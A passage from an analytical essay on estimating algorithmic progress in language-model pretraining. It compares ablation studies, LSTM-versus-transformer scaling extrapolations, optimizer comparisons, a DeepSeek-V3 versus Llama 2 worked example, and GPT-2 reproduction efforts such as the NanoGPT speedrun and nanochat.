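| A simpler normalization formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

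They then trained three complete recipes at a range of sizes. The modern transformer has all the newer components. The retro transformer reverts four of them (activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule) to approximate a recipe from 2017. The third recipe is an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, which processes text one token at a time. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight chips.

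The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a factor of 21.7.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, ran a similar test on somewhat larger models, with about 50 and 110 million parameters. They added layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to calculate the same attention) to a GPT-2-style model, first separately and then together. The table compares the products of the separate gains with the combined measurements from both papers.

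| Comparison | Product of separate gains | Measured together | Fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, retro to modern transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, LSTM to modern transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| Sanderson and colleagues, 50 million parameters | 3.65 | 3.48 | 1.05 |
| Sanderson and colleagues, 110 million parameters | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.07 |

The product is too high in every case. The first two rows have the same fold error because in both it comes from the four newer components. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern recipe work best together, so reverting one part does more damage than it would in an old recipe. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car.

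Some of the discrepancy in their results probably arises, though, because they measured the separate gains on individual training curves but took the combined gain of 1.33 from lines fitted across many sizes. On individual curves, the combined gain from retro to modern is 2.7, so the product of the separate gains, 3.55, is only 1.3 times too high. A reasonable discount for interaction could therefore be anywhere from about 1.05 to 2.7, and nobody has measured it for a large model.

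Sanderson and colleagues class layer normalization and rotary encoding as "compute-independent", meaning they help at every scale, yet the combined gain fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. They class two changes to attention as "compute-dependent" because their multipliers rose with size, from 0.67 to 0.93 for one and from 0.52 to 0.96 for the other. These figures are hard to trust because both changes reached a lower loss than the baseline within the same number of steps in the larger model, so their multipliers there should have been at least 1 by the paper's definition.

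Gundlach and colleagues use estimates from other papers for three things they did not test: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives 75.8, which is about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### Explaining the shortfall with scale

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to two gains that grow with compute. The larger comes from switching from LSTMs to transformers. In their fits, α is 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises from 7.9-fold when the loss is 3.4 above its floor to 29-fold when it is 2.5 above.

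The other gain comes from dividing compute better between parameters and data. Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, put most additional compute into parameters. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain by putting both rules into Chinchilla's loss formula, without training any models to measure it. They calculated that Kaplan scaling wastes more compute as models get larger. They acknowledge that it is often unclear which rule developers followed.

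They then extended both gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of gain | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 352 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

This large-scale total is only 6.5 times short of 22,000, but it leaves out data and tokenizers, which the small-scale total of 75.8 includes. Without them, the small-scale total falls to about 16, and scale has to raise it 210-fold to reach the large-scale total. Adding them to the large-scale total instead raises it to about 16,000, close to 22,000. The explanation therefore relies even more on scale than it appears to from the published shortfalls of 290 and 6.5.

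The large total rests on an extrapolation that an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter puts at five orders of magnitude. That is about right for the transformers, but the extrapolation for the LSTM is longer. The largest LSTM tested had 20.5 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, so its training took about 10^17 FLOP. The extrapolation implies that matching a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would require training an LSTM with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred million times as much as the largest one used.

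The combined gain also depends on which model has the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP budget. The paper defines f so that C is the compute of the old recipe. If the LSTM has that budget, the published fits give the retro transformer an advantage of about 230-fold. The paper reports 1,309 for the two scale-dependent gains together, which matches the fits only if the transformer has that budget. Both comparisons are legitimate, but their results differ by a factor of more than five.

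Small changes in the exponents also have a large effect on the total. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in α between the LSTM and the transformer by 25% in each direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, although this also changes the predicted losses where they had measured the loss. According to a comment on Millidge's post, an earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, which revisions have since halved.

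The statistical error in the fitted exponents is at most 0.001. The greater risk is that the larger LSTMs had worse settings than the larger transformers, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. If better settings would help the larger LSTMs more than the smaller ones, the true difference in α is smaller than the fitted one, and the extrapolated gain could be much smaller too.

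The reconstruction also differs from the 2024 paper on where the gains came from. In that paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was worth a factor of 6.6 (interval 3.2 to 28) at 10^22 FLOP, or about a fifth of the total gain on a log scale. In the reconstruction, the switch to transformers accounts for 72%. The 2024 formula does not give transformers their own exponent, and its yearly trend may absorb some of their advantage, so its estimate could easily be too low. But because the two papers divide the gains so differently, the similarity of their totals could be partly luck.

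I find the general claim, that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs, much more convincing than the figure of 3,360.

### The choice of reference recipe

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old recipe serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2 times that of ordinary transformers. Larger compute budgets are enough to produce the growth relative to LSTMs, without any new inventions.

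*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this result as conclusive evidence against the usual formula, in which capability is the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T. As an extreme alternative it proposes

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, capability would level off at T², no matter how good the algorithms became.

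"Conclusive" is too strong for a result that depends so heavily on one comparison, between LSTMs and transformers. That comparison also has little bearing on the ECI, since nearly every model with a score is a transformer. The modern and retro transformers are more relevant to an index, and they have almost the same α. Even so, if the small difference between 0.093 and 0.089 were real and persisted, it would raise the modern recipe's advantage from about 1.1-fold at 10^16 FLOP to twofold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

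### Whitfill's objection to the 22,000

The shortfall could also arise because the 22,000 is too high. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how the 2024 formula's assumption of equally good recipes across developers can distort the result:

1. The formula estimates how much loss falls with more training data (β) and how much it falls with each passing year (β_year). The yearly rate of progress is β_year/β.
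2. Recipes actually differ between developers, and developers choose how much data to use after seeing how good their recipes are.
3. If developers with better recipes use less data, because they can compete without more, then models with more data tend to have worse recipes. More data looks less useful than it is, so β comes out too low and the rate of progress too high.
4. If developers with better recipes use more data, the bias goes the other way.

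Whitfill simulated this with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when the correlation between recipe quality and the amount of data was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The exact figures depend on how much recipes differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Experiments that keep the recipe fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 paper estimates about 0.04. Whitfill's ninefold figure, a first-pass estimate, comes from the ratio of these values. Dividing the yearly rate by nine would reduce the total from 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3. This is less than the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured on tiny models, so the full correction is probably too large.

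The two values of β also come from different formulas. The formula used for the experiments includes a floor under the loss, but the preferred 2024 formula does not. Without a floor, the same improvement is a smaller percentage of the loss, which lowers β even without selection bias. Omitting the floor should also lower β_year, leaving the ratio about the same, and the 2024 paper reports that adding a floor makes little difference to the doubling time. Whitfill's argument is sound, but the ninefold figure is weak evidence for the size of the bias.

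Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers control the recipe and the compute, as they do in ablations. The ECI method partly meets this recommendation by estimating k within model families.

### Data at larger scale

Data ablations are difficult because loss on one collection of text is a poor way to compare models trained on others. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared datasets at far larger scales than the LSTM experiments. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the paper claims a tenfold efficiency gain for its own dataset, while most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Using 10 instead of 3 as the gain from data would more than triple any total, a bigger change than most architectural components make on their own.

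### Mixture-of-experts models

Published multipliers for mixture-of-experts designs vary even more. Gundlach and colleagues use 2, based on several earlier comparisons. Sanderson and colleagues give a range of 7 to 11 but did not train such a model themselves. The 7 comes from a Google experiment that compared a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one using the same number of operations per token.

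The 11 comes from dividing the chip-hours for Llama 3.1-405B by those for DeepSeek-V3. This attributes the effect of every difference between the two recipes, including the data, to the mixture-of-experts design. The two developers also used different chips. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge these problems and treat the 7 as more reliable. They also cite an earlier DeepSeek model that matched Llama 2-7B with 40% of the compute, a factor of 2.5.

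Some of this variation may reflect scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a formula in which the advantage over an ordinary model depends mainly on the share of parameters that each token uses, and grows with the compute budget. The formula, fitted to designs with less than a sixfold advantage, also predicted the designs above that. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a mostly theoretical paper, identifies conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law rather than the exponents. The multiplier would then be roughly the same at every scale.

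### Optimizers and the importance of tuning

Optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, are the best-studied component, and their history gives reason for caution about the others. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer. Many papers have claimed that newer ones such as Muon, which adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together, need 1.4 to 2 times less compute than AdamW.

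In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW, and the best were only about 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion parameters. Much of the advantage reported in earlier work came from poor settings for AdamW. In one widely used baseline, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A formula fitted to their results predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters.

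Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disagree that the gain has to shrink. They adjusted the learning rate and other settings systematically as models grew, and Muon kept a nearly 1.4-fold advantage from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared. They also explain that such comparisons are delicate because loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute.

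A follow-up paper, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), partly reconciles the two results. Standard Muon again gained only about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant called Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each parameter matrix constant, gained 20 to 30%, and the gain grew with longer training. Hyperball also beat AdamW at eight billion parameters, though the researchers chose the settings for that comparison by hand.

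Two other papers show how much published gains for the same optimizer can differ. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds that Muon needs 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW. *Muon* (2025), which includes tests on mixture-of-experts models, finds that Muon needs about half as much compute as AdamW. The second paper scales Muon's updates to reuse AdamW's settings instead of tuning each optimizer separately.

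| Study | Muon's gain over AdamW | How the gain changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues (2025) | 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters | Shrinks with model size |
| Qiu and colleagues | nearly 1.4 | Steady with model size |
| Wen and colleagues (2026), Hyperball variant | 1.2 to 1.3 | Grows with longer training |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | 1.1 to 1.2 | Steady or growing with batch size |
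| *Muon* | 1.9 to 2.1 | Grows slightly with model size |

The gain also depends on what researchers hold equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) finds that Muon beats AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW leads on language models when training time is equal, because Muon's calculations took more than half of that time. Wen and colleagues (2025) note that a good implementation can reduce this overhead to less than 10%.

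Gains this small are practically undetectable with an index. In the 2025 tests at 1.2 billion parameters, the model trained with Muon had a lower loss than the one trained with AdamW, but averaged 66.98% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for AdamW. Because an index has a typical noise floor of about 3, it can only be used to test the combined effect of many such components.

### A worked example with DeepSeek-V3

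DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 2-70B are useful for comparing the two kinds of estimate because both have disclosed compute and ECI scores. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 and Llama 2-70B scores 113.1. At 4.0 ECI points per factor of e in compute, Llama 2's recipe would need about 150 times its actual 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.2 × 10^26, to match DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 used 3.3 × 10^24, so the index implies that its recipe is about 36 times as efficient as Llama 2's. Using the slopes of the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families instead gives multipliers of 16 and 270.

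Most of the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested contribute nothing here. Llama 2 already had rotary encoding, SwiGLU, RMSNorm and AdamW, and DeepSeek-V3 uses them too. That leaves three differences with published multipliers:

| Component | Cautious estimate | Generous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 2 | 7 |
| Training data | 3 | 10 |
| Tokenizer | 1 | 1.68 |
| Product | 6 | 118 |
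| Discount for interaction | 2.7 | 1.05 |
| Result | 2.2 | 112 |

The elevenfold figure for mixture-of-experts models is not in the table because it comes from DeepSeek-V3 itself. Including it would partly assume the answer.

The index's multiplier of 36 lies between the cautious result of 2.2 and the generous result of 112. The geometric mean of the two results is about 16, which gives a fold error of 2.3, below the typical noise floor. But the range is so wide that the index could hardly have missed it. The index's multiplier is 16 times the cautious result and about a third of the generous one.

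Post-training probably accounts for some of the difference. The published multipliers cover only pretraining, while DeepSeek-V3's score most likely reflects instruction tuning and Llama 2's does not. If tuning added four points, as it did for Qwen2.5-72B, the index's multiplier would fall from 36 to about 13. The product of the published multipliers may also be too low, because it leaves out DeepSeek's changes to attention and its multi-token prediction, for which these studies give no usable compute multiplier. The data estimate matters most, because none of the experiments used either developer's training data.

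## Training old and new recipes side by side

The multipliers for training data are the weakest part of the ablation totals, and multiplying separate gains together adds further error. A reproduction test avoids both problems by measuring all the components together. Researchers either retrain a whole historical recipe, including its data, beside a current one, or measure how much compute current methods need to reach a historical model's score.

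Training old and new recipes side by side is the most direct check on a compute equivalent, which is the compute the reference recipe would need to match a newer model's score. The conversion estimates that amount from a slope fitted to other models, but anyone with enough chips could measure it by training the reference recipe at larger and larger budgets until it reached the score.

Researchers usually scale a modern recipe down until it only just matches an old model, because scaling an old recipe up takes so much compute. By the index, Llama 2's recipe would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to match DeepSeek-V3. Scaling down takes less compute than the old model's own training did. Both directions give the same multiplier if it is constant across compute levels, but if gains grow with compute, scaling down gives the smaller figure.

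### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In September 2026, two researchers published a test that covers recipes and data together. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe and one public text corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and the corpora range from OpenWebText (about nine billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit) to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

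They trained combinations of these at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and the same context length. They tuned the learning rate for each recipe except OLMo-2, whose developers had published suitable settings.

Losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text, so the researchers scored the models on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. To reduce noise, they trained at least three copies of each model in the scaling curves, using different random seeds. To get a multiplier, they took the score that the older recipe or corpus reached at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer one reached the same score.

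| What changed, 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier per year (one standard deviation) | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) | 3.7 |
| Training data | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) | 12.0 |
| Both together | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | 15 |

Progress from year to year was uneven. At 10^19 FLOP, the NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's older one, although it did better at smaller budgets. The Pile, a corpus of 22 sources including medical papers, patents and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText. Little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, so the Pile might score much better on an index that includes programming.

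The researchers compare their result with an estimate by Ho and colleagues that pretraining becomes three times as efficient each year. Over six years that compounds to a factor of 729, so the fold error is about 49. But the estimate's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year, and 1.5 times a year compounds to only 11, so the measured gain is inside the interval but very near the bottom.

The capability index's sixfold yearly rate would compound to about 47,000-fold. That comparison is less fair, because the index also reflects post-training and its rate comes from more recent models.

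### Why 12.0 times 3.7 came to 15

If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44, but the joint measurement is a third of that. With the newest data already in place, the newer model recipe seems to add a factor of about 1.25 instead of 3.7.

The researchers nevertheless describe the gains from recipe and corpus as mostly independent. They trained one model for each of the 49 pairings of recipe and corpus, using 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP per model, and fitted a formula in which the recipe and the corpus each add a fixed number of points to the score. The formula explained 88% of the variation in scores.

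The 88% figure is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. If both gains had arrived evenly over the years and scores rose in proportion to log compute, the additive formula would still explain about 97% of the variation across the grid, even with an overlap large enough to reduce 44 to 15. The overlap would be large only where the newest recipes are combined with the newest data, and differences between corpora would dominate everywhere else. So 88% is compatible with a threefold shortfall and doesn't justify multiplying the two gains.

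Part of the shortfall could come from converting points into compute. If scores rise faster with compute on the newer corpus, the same gain in points corresponds to less compute there. But the slope would have to be nearly six times as steep to explain the whole shortfall, which is hard to believe.

Noise probably contributes as well. The error ranges for the joint gain and the data gain are wide enough that the newer recipe could add nothing to the gain from the newest data, or could as much as roughly double it. The researchers also think the recipe multipliers are more uncertain than the reported ranges show, because they could tune only a limited number of settings. Either way, 15 is the better figure to compare with a compute equivalent, because a compute equivalent compares whole recipes. Even with 44, the fold error would be 16.

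### What could fill the gap to 729

The researchers first blame the small scale of their experiments. Some innovations help only in large models or with long texts. Others, such as techniques that keep very large training runs stable, make bigger compute budgets usable but save no compute in small runs. Fits by Gundlach and colleagues give a rough estimate for ordinary transformers, in which a modern one's advantage over an old one grows by less than a factor of two between 10^19 and 10^24 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts designs, which OLMo-2 doesn't use, could add another factor of two or more.

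The figure for data could rise or fall with scale. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 5.8 billion tokens, which fits inside OpenWebText. At 10^21 FLOP, the same ratio requires 58 billion tokens, or more than six passes over the same text, so the old corpus would fall further behind. On the other hand, the researchers suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text.

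The test's design also excludes a gain that the researchers don't list among their reasons. They chose the best model size for every recipe at every budget, so GPT-2's recipe benefited from knowledge that nobody had in 2019 about how to balance model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this knowledge was worth a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and less at smaller budgets.

Tokenizers can explain only a little. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 1.6 for them, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a combined factor of less than 1.5 to tokenizers and four other changes. In a small direct test mentioned in Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), a contestant in a training race switched to a better tokenizer and finished in 2.77 minutes, when the record was 2.99.

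The effect of the untested data sources is harder to estimate. Most of the corpora are selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl, so the test leaves out synthetic text, text that experts wrote for training, and material from new sources. Changing the web corpus in a training project called nanochat saved a factor of about 1.4 in early 2026, which gives some idea of how much one good change can help. Synthetic data could help far more, but these experiments can't measure its effect.

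Easy benchmarks could also have understated the gain. Mertens and colleagues found that the spread in efficiency between models was several times wider on hard mathematics than on MMLU-Pro, so the choice of test could plausibly change a multiplier by a factor of a few. A different test would not necessarily raise the multiplier, because filtering for educational web pages suits the kind of question in OLMES.

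Multiplying factors of 2 for scale, 2 for mixture of experts, 3.7 for model size and 1.6 for tokenizers gives about 24, which would leave only a factor of two for new data and harder benchmarks. Together, these factors could explain the gap. But most of the 24 comes from formulas and from experiments on other models, and multiplying such figures is risky because recipes and data overlap. It is at least as likely that threefold a year is too high for pretraining, as Whitfill's argument about selection bias suggests.

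### The race to GPT-2's loss

Hobbyists and researchers have also tried to match GPT-2 itself. The best-documented attempt is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The race began from llm.c, a compact training program by the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In May 2024, llm.c took 45 minutes to train a model the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to that loss.

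Jordan, who founded the race, bars contestants from changing the training or validation text. They must also submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target. The times below come from Jordan and from Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026).

| When | Record | Speedup over llm.c |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 12.0 minutes | 3.8 |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | 15 |
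| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31 |
| Before 28 October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403 |

These are gains in time, and a run can get faster without using less compute. Contestants have saved time by upgrading PyTorch, sending data between chips more efficiently, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips perform faster. None of these changes reduces the number of operations as counted by 6ND.

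For the early records, token counts offer a simple way to separate FLOP savings from other sources of speedup. By January 2025 contestants needed 0.73 billion tokens, 13.7 times fewer than the ten billion llm.c had needed. If compute per token had stayed the same, FLOP savings would explain all but a factor of 1.1 of the 15-fold speedup.

In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach also found that faster code and higher chip utilization together contributed a factor of about 1.1 in the race up to early 2026. He had AI models estimate the FLOP behind each record from its code and logs. The factor seems low given how many records came from faster code; the PyTorch upgrade of October 2024 alone cut the time by 8%. One reason is that llm.c was already highly optimized, so contestants had little speed left to gain.

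The yearly rate depends on the period over which the gain is spread. A 30-fold saving in under two years is more than sixfold a year. But the starting recipe dates from 2019, and many early contestants were applying techniques that others had invented since. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 and gets a factor of 1.61 a year. This is fairer for comparing recipes of different ages, although contestants optimizing for a single target probably find tricks that would not help anyone else.

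The record of 6.7 seconds is an extreme example of such tricks. Brunborg used the computer's idle processors to build a table of which words tend to follow a given sequence in 37 billion tokens of text, and the model used the table when making predictions. The loss on rare passages, such as lines from *The Merchant of Venice*, fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, but most of the benefit came from ordinary stock phrases.

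This improves text prediction, and it cut the previous record by 83%. But the table draws on 50 times as much text as the January 2025 models trained on, and recalling a phrase is a poor substitute for the abilities a capability index measures. A sixfold speedup at equal loss would probably be a much smaller multiplier on the index.

A separate track of the race counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the optimizer, its schedules, the starting parameters and a few settings, so FLOP fall roughly in proportion to steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that made about 10,000 attempts over two weeks, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction.

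Gains on small models seem to carry over partly to larger ones. Jordan scaled the October 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2, and matched that model on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, for $233. Karpathy's replication had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The small models of that date were ahead by more, a factor of 3.4 to 3.8. The targets differ, so the drop is only suggestive, but Gundlach also finds slightly larger gains at the small size.

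### Matching GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks

The race fixes the training text, so it can't measure progress in data. Karpathy's newer project, nanochat, allows any training data. Contestants have to beat the largest GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, a composite of 22 evaluations. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) reports reaching that score in three hours for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019, a roughly 600-fold fall in cost.

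Most of that fall has nothing to do with the recipe. Karpathy has put GPT-2's training at about 100 billion tokens, which gives 9 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The nanochat run used 4.3 × 10^19. The cost and peak speed of the chips then determine the rest:

| Part of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Fewer FLOP | 21 |
| More peak FLOP per dollar from the chips | 6.3 |
| Higher utilization of the chips | 4.5 |
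| Total | about 590 |

The calculation uses the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. It implies that OpenAI ran its chips at about 11% of their peak and Karpathy at 50%. Gundlach thinks the GPT-2 token count, the weak point in the calculation, could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If OpenAI used three times as many tokens as assumed, the FLOP saving rises to a factor of 62 and the utilization factor falls to 1.5. The total stays the same because it depends only on what the two runs cost.

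Gundlach made a similar calculation for Karpathy's 2024 replication, pricing it at $672 and attributing a factor of about 10 of the reduction in cost to cheaper chips, 3 to fewer FLOP, and 2.25 to utilization and other software gains. That calculation assumes an H100 peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the chip's ordinary 16-bit peak. Using the ordinary peak would roughly halve the chip factor and raise the software factor to about 4.5, in line with the table.

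Whitfill estimates a much larger contribution from faster code. He puts the speedup since 2019 at 707-fold on the same hardware. FLOP savings of 1.6 to 1.7 times a year would explain a factor of about 30, leaving a factor of more than 20 for faster code. Some of that depends on what counts as better code. Old code running on a new chip would not use the chip's fast 16-bit circuits, so their benefit can be credited to either the code or the chip. FLOP savings don't depend on that choice, and the two analysts nearly agree about them.

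The later nanochat runs show that time and compute can move in opposite directions. nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives the FLOP only for the January run. The other figures are estimates from model sizes and token counts, on the assumption that compute per token depended only on model size.

| Run (2026) | Main change | Hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Starting point | 3.04 | 4.3 × 10^19 |
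| 2 February | 8-bit arithmetic, larger model | 2.91 | 4.8 × 10^19 |
| 5 February | Larger batches | 2.76 | 4.7 × 10^19 |
| 3 March | New training data (ClimbMix) | 2.02 | 3.4 × 10^19 |
| 9 March | Changes found by an AI agent | 1.80 | 3.1 × 10^19 |

The 8-bit run set a speed record while using about 12% more compute than the run before it. An analyst who used training time to measure algorithmic efficiency would conclude that efficiency had risen when it had fallen. From January to March, training time fell by a factor of 1.7, but compute fell by a factor of only about 1.4.

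The change of data in March cut both time and compute by a factor of about 1.4. Karpathy had tried several other corpora before ClimbMix, all with worse results, so using a newer corpus did not guarantee an improvement.

Benchmark scores are noisy targets. Karpathy trained the 3 March model seven times with identical settings and got CORE scores from 0.251 to 0.268. The average beat GPT-2, but only four of the seven runs did. Judging by the score of a much larger model, that spread corresponds to a factor of 1.6 to 2 in compute. Because of this noise, nanochat also tracks validation loss, which is smoother but can't be compared once the data changes.

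Models with the same loss can also differ in ability. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026) describes GPT-2-style models that had a lower loss than OpenAI's small model on a test set but did worse after fine-tuning to follow instructions. Its leading explanation is that OpenAI trained its model on far more text than was optimal for the compute. If so, a reproduction that stops at equal loss can overstate the compute saved for later uses of the model.

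With compute separated from time and cost, the GPT-2 reproductions can be set against the same threefold yearly rate:

| Test | Target | Measured FLOP saving | Predicted at 3-fold a year | Fold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes and corpora, 2019 and 2025 | Ten-benchmark average | 15 | 729 | 49 |
| Speedrun to March 2026 | Loss, with fixed data | about 30 | 2,200 | 73 |
| The same, with a data gain added | Loss and HellaSwag | about 300 | 2,200 | 7 |
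| nanochat, 9 March 2026 | 22-benchmark composite | 29 | 2,200 | 76 |

In the third row, Gundlach tries to include data. Karpathy's small replication matched GPT-2 small on HellaSwag with under ten billion tokens, and OpenAI may have used about 100 billion, so Gundlach multiplies the speedrun gain by ten. But 100 billion tokens would be about 800 per parameter, so much of that tenfold reduction may come from stopping training at a more sensible point. For the largest GPT-2, which was closer to the right balance of tokens and parameters, the same comparison gives only a three- to fourfold reduction.

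Multiplying the speedrun's gain of 30 by the further gain of three or four predicts a saving of about a factor of 100 for the largest GPT-2, but the nanochat run of 9 March saved a factor of 29. Some speedrun techniques did not work in Karpathy's larger models, and the two gains probably overlap, as they did in the recipe-and-corpus experiment.

The measured yearly rates are 1.5 to 1.6 for nanochat, 1.57 for the recipes and corpora, and 1.61 for the speedrun. They agree partly by luck, because the speedrun figure excludes improvements in training data. But even if GPT-2 used three times as many tokens as Karpathy thinks, the nanochat rate would rise only to about 1.8, so small pretraining runs give little support for a yearly rate of 3.

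### The missing tests above 10^21 FLOP

No public reproduction test seems to reach 10^21 FLOP. GPT-2 itself used slightly less than that, based on the usual estimate of its training tokens, and the modern runs that match its performance use a small fraction of its compute. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b gives a higher rate at a larger scale, but the evidence is much less direct.

The nearest public run uses a modern recipe and has no matching run with an older one. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) trained a model with 3.85 billion parameters on 65.3 billion tokens, using about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. It scored 0.384 on CORE, far above GPT-2, with perhaps 1.7 times GPT-2's compute. Calculating a multiplier would require finding an older model with known compute and the same score, or training GPT-2's recipe until it reached that score.

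Vergnes's results also show that a composite score can easily mislead. The model scored 0.338 after training on 57.3 billion tokens with a context length of 1,024 tokens. Training on the last eight billion tokens, with the context length doubled, raised the score to 0.384. This final stage added only 14% to the compute but accounted for more than a third of the model's lead over GPT-2, so most of the gain must come from something other than the amount of training.

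A reproduction directly relevant to the ECI would need to be larger still, because the models in its fitted families start at around 10^22 FLOP. At the price Vergnes paid per operation, repeating the 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP used to train Llama 2-7B would cost about $56,000. Meta has not released the training data, so a fully open OLMo model would be a better reference. Researchers could measure a compute equivalent, which analysts have so far only inferred, by training the OLMo recipe at two or three budgets alongside a newer open recipe and scoring every model on the benchmarks in the index.

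## Distillation, test-targeted training and reasoning as sources of error

Even if researchers trained an OLMo recipe beside a newer one, they would have to decide what to count as the newer recipe's compute. Developers can raise a model's index score while adding little or nothing to its disclosed pretraining compute. They can train it on another model's outputs, prepare it for benchmark-style questions, teach it to reason at length before answering, or concentrate on the skills the index covers. The conversion counts the resulting gains as extra pretraining compute.

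### Distillation and synthetic data

A distilled model (the student) often learns from the probabilities that the larger model (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the correct token alone. DistilBERT, an early example, was distilled from Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute.

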